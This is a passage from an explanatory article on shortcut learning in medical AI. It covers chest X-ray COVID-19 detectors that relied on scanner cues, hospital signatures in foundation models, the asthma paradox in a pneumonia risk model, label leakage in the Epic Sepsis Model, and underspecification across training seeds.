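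The gap remained when the researchers tested two other explanations for it. Simpler models showed the same gap, so it was not limited to large networks, which might be unusually prone to shortcuts. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This check was needed because the two datasets defined a positive case differently, and images from scientific papers probably show clearer signs of disease than images of everyone with a positive swab.

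Explanation tools suggested that the networks relied on the edges of the image, the position of the shoulders and the letters that mark left and right. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by editing X-rays. In one COVID-negative X-ray, replacing the letter marker with one from a positive X-ray raised the predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about even. In another, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised it from about 1 in 76,000 to nearly 1%. The researchers repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of them changed the output as much. The networks also sometimes responded to the lungs.

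These detectors probably did little direct harm. According to the Allen School, at least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for patient care. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Shortcuts that still work at the new hospital

External validation exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops working at the new site. The difference in shoulder position appeared in both datasets in the COVID-19 study, so some of the 0.76 may come from a shortcut. Networks could also predict a patient's sex, and the direction of the X-ray view, with an AUC of at least 0.949 on the dataset they hadn't trained on. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector can use it in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority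 of their networks' performance. That seems reasonable, but they inferred it from these facts and did not measure it.

Zech and colleagues give the example of portable scanners, which staff use for patients who are too ill to move. If 80% of pneumonia patients and 40% of other patients get a portable scan (these numbers are invented), then by the same formula, a network that recognises only portable scans has an AUC of 0.70. It will score 0.70 at every hospital with the same habits, however many are tested. But it would be almost useless to a doctor, who already knows which scanner was used. The same is true of a network that detects a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors have inserted to treat it.

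A drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that external scores can be higher or lower than internal ones because the labels or the mix of patients differ. A model trained on noisy labels could easily do better on a small outside set that a doctor has labelled carefully. External validation therefore tests whether performance carries over to particular places, and finding out why it does or doesn't takes further experiments, such as those with edited X-rays.

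### Contrast and sharpness

Cropping the images to the lungs would remove the markers and edges, but scanners also differ in contrast and sharpness, which affect the whole image. Disease changes contrast too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to check a dataset for these cues before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

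The researchers took 46,894 normal X-rays, split them at random and changed the contrast of one half. They then trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because the split was random and none of the patients had a recorded disease, the network could use only contrast. They built a second detector for sharpness in the same way. They tested both detectors on a COVID-19 dataset from Henry Ford Health, which had collected positive and negative X-rays at the same hospitals over the same months. To pass, each detector had to perform close to chance on the original images and almost perfectly once the researchers had added its cue to one class.

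On COVIDx, a public dataset, the sharpness detector separated COVID-19 patients from the others with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with an AUC of 0.81, although neither had been trained to detect COVID-19. On three datasets assembled by medical institutions, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. The researchers then trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data.

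| Training data | AUC on held-out test | AUC on three outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The classifier with the perfect score was close to useless elsewhere, while the mediocre scorer worked about equally well everywhere. COVIDx probably contains other shortcuts, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole drop. The detectors also find only the cues that their designers anticipated.

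The comparison suggests that careful data collection is the best protection. One of the three clean datasets came from Valencia, as did DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset. Zhang and colleagues used positive and negative X-rays that the same group of hospitals had taken in early 2020, whereas DeGrave and colleagues had paired Valencian positives with older negatives from one hospital. The choice of negatives seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of positives.

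### Hospital signatures in newer models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large image encoder trained on huge numbers of pictures, and train a small classifier on its embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces. These models still contain hospital signatures. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) revived a 2011 test called "Name That Dataset" and found that networks could still identify which large public collection a chest X-ray came from. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that performance fell systematically when models moved from one collection to another.

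Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, examined 18 public models using 20,000 chest X-rays from 79 American sites. On average, a simple classifier on a model's embeddings identified which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner for 85.7% of X-rays, compared with 31.9% for always naming the most common one. It identified which of 37 institutions the X-ray came from in 46.6% of cases, compared with 20.3% for always naming the most common one. Only three of the 18 models list any of the study's X-ray collections among their training data, and several were trained on everyday photographs or tissue slides, so a network evidently doesn't need to have seen many X-rays to pick up the scanner's make.

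The evidence is most detailed in pathology, where laboratories stain thin slices of tissue and scan them. Stains and scanners vary between laboratories. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of them. The models' diagnostic errors tended to come from confusing a sample with others from the same centre.

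As with race in X-rays, the presence of this information doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on it. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, went further by measuring which of the two signals is stronger. For each image, they found the average distance $d_T$ to the five nearest images of the same tissue type from other centres, and the average distance $d_C$ to the five nearest images of a different tissue type from the same centre. The margin is

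$$m = \frac{d_C - d_T}{d_C + d_T}$$

The margin is positive when images group by biology and negative when they group by centre. On lymph-node tissue, 20 pathology models all strongly encoded both tissue type and centre, with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 for tumour against normal tissue and 0.91 to 1.00 for the centre. But their median margins ranged from 0.20 to −0.44. In the best model on this measure, 9% of images were at least as close to the wrong tissue type from the same centre as to the right type from another centre, compared with 99% in the worst.

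Grisi and colleagues then trained small classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation across three benchmarks of 0.88 to 0.93 for centres in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 for new ones. The margin therefore gives some warning of which models will rely on the shortcut if the data contains one, but only for a cue that somebody has already identified and labelled.

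The data often contains such a shortcut. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive with tissue from more than 140 institutions, each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. As *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out, the code therefore predicts the cancer type perfectly, much as in the COVID-19 datasets.

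### Fine-tuning on matched images

Earlier corrections had limited success. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* describes a study of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which even standardising the stain colours and adjusting the embeddings together didn't eliminate the drops in performance between centres. Newer methods instead train on the same tissue scanned in several ways. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) added a layer trained this way to five models. The models' predictions of a lung-cancer mutation then varied less between scanners and were more accurate.

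*Contrastive fine-tuning* adjusts the models themselves, using a method called SPECTRA. Its training images show 16,278 spots of tissue under different combinations of stain and scanner. The model gets an image of a spot under one combination and must find the same spot among 900 images that all share another combination. Recognising the stain or scanner doesn't help it choose between those images, so it has to match the tissue.

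The study scores models on a robustness index. Of an image's near neighbours that share either its tissue type or its centre, but not both, the index is the fraction that share the tissue type. It rose for all seven models, from a range of 0.47 to 0.86 to a range of 0.84 to 0.91, though the researchers also used the index to decide when to stop training, which inflates this gain. The average AUC on 38 cancer classification tasks also rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. But calibration got worse for four of the seven, and accuracy on one set of images from the Atlas fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by five percentage points on average. Accuracy may have fallen because the models stopped using the link between institution and cancer, or because they lost useful biological information. The experiments can't distinguish the two.

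Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. The most striking result came from five Dutch centres that played no part in the fine-tuning, where one model's natural groupings of images originally scored 0.46 for agreement with the centre and 0.00 for agreement with the presence of tumour (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.01 for centre and 0.67 for tumour. This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to new hospitals, though *Contrastive fine-tuning* notes that Filiot and colleagues had not published enough detail for anyone to reproduce the method.

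A laboratory can rescan a slide as often as it likes, but getting matched X-rays from a second machine means giving the patient another dose of radiation. Instead of using matched images, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, penalised a network during training when it relied more on the background than on the lungs, or too heavily on brightness, texture or shape alone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.899 to 0.931. But they measured this on a held-out part of a database pooled from many hospitals, the kind of test on which the pneumonia network had scored 0.931 by recognising Mount Sinai.

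## Clinical risk models that learned from doctors' decisions

Hospital records reflect doctors' decisions as well as the scanners used. When a doctor orders a blood test, starts antibiotics or moves a patient to intensive care, the record changes, and the patient's chances may change too. A model trained on such records can use these decisions as cues, so it may predict accurately but be no help to a doctor who has yet to decide. Researchers found this kind of fault in a pneumonia model in the 1990s, before any hospital relied on it. The Epic Sepsis Model, which has a related fault, was already running in hundreds of American hospitals when independent researchers showed that it performed poorly.

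### Why asthma predicted survival

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight and adds up the results. On another dataset the networks were ahead by only about 0.02.

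The project also tested a program that learned readable rules and was less accurate than the networks. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This is medically backwards, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their death rate.

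The problem is that a model trained on these records estimates an average over the care that patients actually got:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{asthma})\, P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, c)$$

Here $c$ stands for the type of care. But a doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs to know what would happen at home. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die under their usual care. If 95% of asthmatic patients get intensive care and the rest go home, their overall death rate is 5.75%. The model will correctly predict that they die about half as often as the other patients. If the hospital then sends them all home because of that prediction, 20% of them will die.

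A held-out test can't expose this fault, because doctors treated the test patients the same way as the training patients. As with the portable scanners, external validation wouldn't expose it either if doctors elsewhere have the same habits. The prediction fails only when somebody acts on it, so using the model itself causes the distribution shift.

The researchers could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma by removing asthmatic patients from the training data, deleting the asthma input, or relabelling the asthmatic patients as deaths. But they set the network aside because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and nobody would have seen a rule saying so. They used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma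 lowered risk, but the researchers could set the weight on asthma to zero or make it positive.

This decision reduced measured accuracy somewhat. The loss in real accuracy is harder to estimate, because some of the network's advantage may have come from other patterns like the asthma one, which raise the test score but make the advice worse.

### Reading and editing a risk model

Caruana and colleagues later went back to one of the datasets with a newer kind of model. The data covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86% died, with 46 pieces of information about each. The model is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, and it calculates the probability of death $p$ as follows:

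$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Each $f_j$ can be a curve of any shape, whereas ordinary logistic regression allows only a straight line for each input. The algorithm learns the curve from the data, and a doctor can view it as a graph. The terms $f_{jk}$ cover pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and appear as heat maps. The final model used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

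To predict a patient's risk, the model adds up the heights of the graphs. The starting value is about −2.2, which corresponds to the average risk of roughly 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient's other features add nothing, the total is about −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. A doctor who disagrees with the prediction can see how much each graph contributed to it.

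The researchers compared this model with others on the pneumonia data and on a much larger set of records used to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
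| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable model was at least as accurate as the others on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk on the same work, reports that the model also matched the best of the 1990s neural networks.

The graph for asthma again showed lower risk. A doctor can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, and the other graphs stay as they were. Deleting the asthma input and retraining is less reliable, because the new model can shift some of the effect onto related inputs, such as wheezing.

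The graphs also showed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that this is because these patients, like those with asthma, may get earlier and more aggressive care. Patients with no blood urea measurement also had a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. The graph for heart rate had a strange flat stretch, and the data turned out to contain no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the records had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

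Reading the graphs has limits. A graph shows exactly how the model uses an input, but not why the pattern exists. The slight jump in pneumonia risk at age 67, for example, might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, or it might be noise. An editor also can't work out from the data how far to raise the asthma graph, because the data contain little information about what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest contributions to the risk of each of three patients.

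### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In a 2017 talk, Caruana argued that even an AUC of 0.95 on test data is not enough to make a medical model safe to use, and that an expert must first be able to understand and edit it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a more general case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019).

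Rudin criticises the common practice of keeping a complicated model and building a second, simpler one to explain it. If the simpler model matched the original in every case, the original would be unnecessary. If it matches in only 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data such as lab results and patient histories. Many quite different models often do about equally well on such data, and Rudin thinks at least one of them is likely to be simple. For example, on data from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used for this purpose. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when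 an interpretable model performs as well.

The pneumonia results fit this argument, but the argument is weaker for images. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, which mean nothing individually, and the experiments on invisible patterns suggest that restricting a network to features people can recognise does reduce its accuracy. Rudin accepts that images are harder, and has worked on classifiers that explain a decision by showing similar parts of known examples.

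The philosopher Alex John London objected in 2019 that medicine doesn't usually require this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. If a black-box model is more accurate, London argues, insisting on an interpretable one could harm patients.

the comparison with aspirin supports a stricter test than the one most models get, because good evidence for a drug comes from giving it to patients and seeing what happens. A held-out test doesn't do that. The pneumonia project did plan a clinical trial, but its researchers thought the neural network was too risky to include.

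People can also miss a model's errors even when they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted something every doctor knows, but a fault that looked medically sensible would be much easier to miss.

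### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment can save lives, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise in time. Epic Systems, whose records software many American hospitals use, developed a model to warn doctors when a patient may have it. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes the original version as a logistic regression trained on data from three health systems. Its inputs include demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, lab results, medications and procedures. The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 throughout a patient's stay, as often as every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.

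Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked at Epic, tested the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. Its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the warning score the hospitals already used. But patients typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff first took blood to measure lactate, a test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Some of this delay may be because the hospitals didn't run the model in their emergency departments.

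The results at the University of Michigan were worse. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults, with sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Sepsis occurred in only 12% of the flagged stays, compared with 7% of all stays.

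Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021). Epic had used billing codes to determine who had sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he didn't think its own analysis was wrong.

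Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The threshold affects the number of false alarms, but the study's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and the choice can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The objection about tuning is better, since the study didn't test a tuned model.

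Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, the patients an alert could help most. But they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 stays to find each one. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic cited other evidence from 11,500 patients that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

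The original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to a later study described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Another later study, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, found that the model was more accurate than simpler scores at its highest thresholds, but missed a larger share of cases and gave later warnings.

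### Scores from before treatment began

Doctors often begin treating sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria for it. A study may therefore count a score that rises after they order antibiotics as an early prediction, even though it gives the doctors no new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) call this label leakage in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. To measure it, they calculated a sepsis prediction model's performance on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They did this three times, each time using the patient's highest score up to a different cut-off time.

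| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers excluded everything after the first such order, the model did no better than guessing.

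Less information is also available early in a stay, so this doesn't prove that the model was copying the doctors. A typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues tested whether this explained the result by comparing patients with similar numbers of orders. The model still did worse before treatment, although the gap was smaller for patients with more data. They also trained a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two cut-offs, compared with a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 for Epic's model.

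So more than half of the drop also occurred in a model that couldn't see the orders, because early prediction is difficult. The rest of the drop suggests that Epic's model did depend on signs of clinical suspicion, which is plausible because antibiotics were among its inputs. Leaving out scores after a blood culture order reduced the AUC to 0.53, while leaving out those after an order for fluids barely changed it. Doctors may order blood cultures when they already strongly suspect sepsis.

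The pneumonia and sepsis models both went wrong because medical records contain the effects of care. Care had improved outcomes for pneumonia patients with a dangerous condition, so the condition looked safe in the data and the model's advice would have been dangerous. The sepsis model could use signs of care to identify patients whom doctors had already identified, so its alerts were often useless.

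Reading the sepsis model's weights probably wouldn't have revealed this, because it is reasonable for antibiotics to raise a patient's predicted risk of sepsis. The problem is when the information arrives, which the weights don't show. Logistic regression is normally one of the most readable types of model, but Rudin counts any proprietary model as a black box, however simple its formula. Epic said that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Even so, measuring the problem took a test organised around the timing of treatment.

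An alert can still be useful if it makes people act faster on a suspicion they already have. In a randomised study at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system that used Epic's original model, emergency patients got antibiotics significantly faster when doctors and pharmacists could see the sepsis alerts. They also did better on a combined measure of days alive and out of hospital. Yasir Tarabichi of MetroHealth said that studies of a score in isolation don't reflect how hospitals use it. However, Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and colleagues in which Epic's model did not improve the time to antibiotics. The benefit may depend on who gets the alert and what they are supposed to do about it.

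### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that Epic said did not exist when it developed the first model. The new version combines many decision trees instead of using logistic regression, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

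*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested locally tuned versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It also repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before clinicians' first order | Flagged patients with sepsis |
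|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

The last column uses thresholds that catch 60% of sepsis cases. The new version did better than the old one at every site, and the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers removed scores that came after clinicians' first order. This is good evidence that the revision fixed much of the timing problem. When the model correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the site.

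False alarms remain a problem. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The model also can't give reliable scores during a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

Doctors' decisions also remain part of the definition of sepsis that the new model learned from. When researchers apply the Sepsis-3 criteria to records, they count a patient as having a suspected infection only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed therefore count as not having sepsis. An alert can also help a patient meet the definition, by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics. The 2026 study took place while the alerts were live, so this could have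 inflated its results. The effect was probably small, because the new model replaced an older alert system and the sepsis rate didn't change noticeably afterwards.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the new model without showing its scores to staff. They used the standard version, with no local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score, as most studies do, but 0.62 when they judged the predictions separately, hour by hour, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

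They argue that using the highest score overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it ignores any false alarms from earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours in this study, so they have little time to trigger an alert. But the four-system study also evaluated predictions separately, with a 12-hour window, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Local tuning and the different ways of combining results over time may each explain some of the difference.

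In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. In Boston, the new model's advance warnings came a median of 2 hours before patients met the definition. A model can therefore warn before a patient meets the definition but after a doctor would have started treatment, so the comparison with clinicians' first orders is more informative.

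TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* (2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model across published studies. Epic replied that most of these studies tested its first-generation models, which is a fair objection to using that figure to judge the new version.

Epic's separate model for children has also done poorly. *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* (TechTarget, 2026) describes a test on 166,943 emergency visits in New York, in which the model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases. The rarity of sepsis, at about one visit in 900, partly explains why only 3% of the model's alerts were right, but not why it missed nearly two-thirds of the cases.

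Other developers explicitly aim for early detection. In May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University that is meant to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The university reports nearly 20% fewer deaths in dozens of hospitals, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). Deaths are a better measure than the AUC here because they show whether the warnings changed patients' outcomes.

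Hospitals have been slow to replace Epic's original model. By August 2025, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues cite, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

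## Equally accurate models that behave differently in use

The faults in the pneumonia and sepsis models came from their records, so retraining on the same records would probably have reproduced the faults. Other faults vary by chance from one training run to the next. A developer can train the same system twice, with the same data and settings, and get two models with the same test score that behave differently in new conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) reports this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, patient records and genetics. The study came mainly from Google and first appeared in 2020.

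D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, call the full procedure for training and validating a model a pipeline. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable. The paper describes the problem as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and the ones the pipeline enforces. Often the only requirement it enforces is accuracy on held-out data.

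### The set F*

Let $R(f)$ be the risk of a model $f$, meaning its expected loss on new cases from the training distribution. $F^*$ is the set of models whose risk is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible:

$$F^* = \Big\{ f \in F : R(f) \le \min_{g \in F} R(g) + \varepsilon \Big\}$$

Successful training returns a member of this set. Which member it returns can depend on arbitrary details, such as the random starting values of the model's parameters, the order of the training examples, or the hardware. A good held-out score is evidence that the model belongs to $F^*$, but it can't identify which member the model is, because any other member would have scored about as well.

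Statisticians call a set like this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set by error on a test set, because nobody can measure the true risk exactly. The set contains every model whose test error is within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen reference model's, and the right $\varepsilon$ depends on the application.

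The same thing happens when an equation has too many unknowns. Suppose a model predicts a number by calculating $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are cues and training sets the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. In every training example, both cues equal 1 and the right answer is 10. The data therefore give only one equation for two unknowns, $w_1 + w_2 = 10$, and infinitely many pairs of weights solve it.

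The starting weights determine which solution training finds. Because the cues are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

| Starting weights | Weights after training | Prediction when both cues are 1 | Prediction when only $x_1$ is 1 | Prediction when only $x_2$ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
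| 4 and −2 | 8 and 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| −3 and 3 | 2 and 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

All three models get a perfect score on any held-out test in which the cues agree, but they give very different answers when one cue disappears. More examples in which the cues agree wouldn't distinguish between the models, however many were added, because each would give the same equation. One example with only $x_1$ present and a correct answer of 10 would fix the weights at 10 and 0.

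### Retraining with a different seed

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Changing it changes a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, which shouldn't matter to anyone using the model. To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same system many times with different seeds and confirmed that the copies had practically equal held-out scores. They then gave every copy a set of stress tests, each checking one required behaviour that average accuracy doesn't measure. If the copies differ widely on a stress test, that behaviour is underspecified, meaning that it depends on the random seed.

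For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet. They stress-tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet's test photographs with common kinds of damage, such as pixelation and motion blur. According to D'Amour and Heller, accuracy on some of these tests varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than it did on the undamaged photographs. A copy's accuracy on one kind of damage was also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a larger model, even though it had already learned from 300 million images and they varied the seed only in the last stage of its training.

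One of the medical systems looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was trained without photographs from one type of camera, and when tested on photographs from that camera, the copies varied in performance more than their held-out scores suggested. Another system recognised skin conditions. Its overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but its accuracy for particular skin types varied. Some of the skin-type labels may be wrong, because trained laypeople estimated them from photographs. Both were research systems, not products in clinical use.

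A model for predicting acute kidney injury had a problem related to the one in the sepsis models. Retrained versions of the kidney model differed in how much they relied on signs of illness and how much on the way the hospital operates. A hospital could therefore get a version that mostly tracks illness or one that relies more on staff routines, and it couldn't tell which from the held-out score.

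In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) further trained six copies of a released speech-recognition model on 460 hours of clean recorded speech, each with a different random seed. On held-out recordings from the same source, the copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy with the best held-out score had the highest error rate.

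The copies also differed in how well they worked for different groups. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rates, the gap between the best and worst copies was 4.68 points. The margin of error researchers normally report, which comes from resampling the test recordings for a single model, was only 1.76 points wide. When Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours of more varied speech, the differences between copies mostly shrank, though some remained. Going through the 460 hours three times instead of once didn't shrink them.

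### Three kinds of stress test

Some stress tests, such as the skin-type test, break down the results by subgroup. This can reveal a weakness in one group that good results for everyone else would hide in the average. Other tests use data from a shifted distribution, such as photographs from an unfamiliar camera or pixelated images. A third kind changes only one property of an input and compares the outputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the letter markers on chest X-rays.

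A matched alteration gives the clearest evidence about a particular cue because it changes nothing else. A shifted dataset is closer to real use, but a drop in accuracy can be hard to explain because several things usually change at once.

All three approaches require somebody to think of the behaviour first. Researchers tested the eye-disease system on a new camera because they suspected that cameras might matter, but a model that passes that test could still fail because of something nobody suspected. The ImageNet-C results also suggest that a developer can't assume a model that performs well under one kind of damage will perform well under another. D'Amour and Heller expect developers to keep revising their stress tests, because a system's requirements and the world around it both change.

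### When the data reward the wrong cue, and when they can't decide

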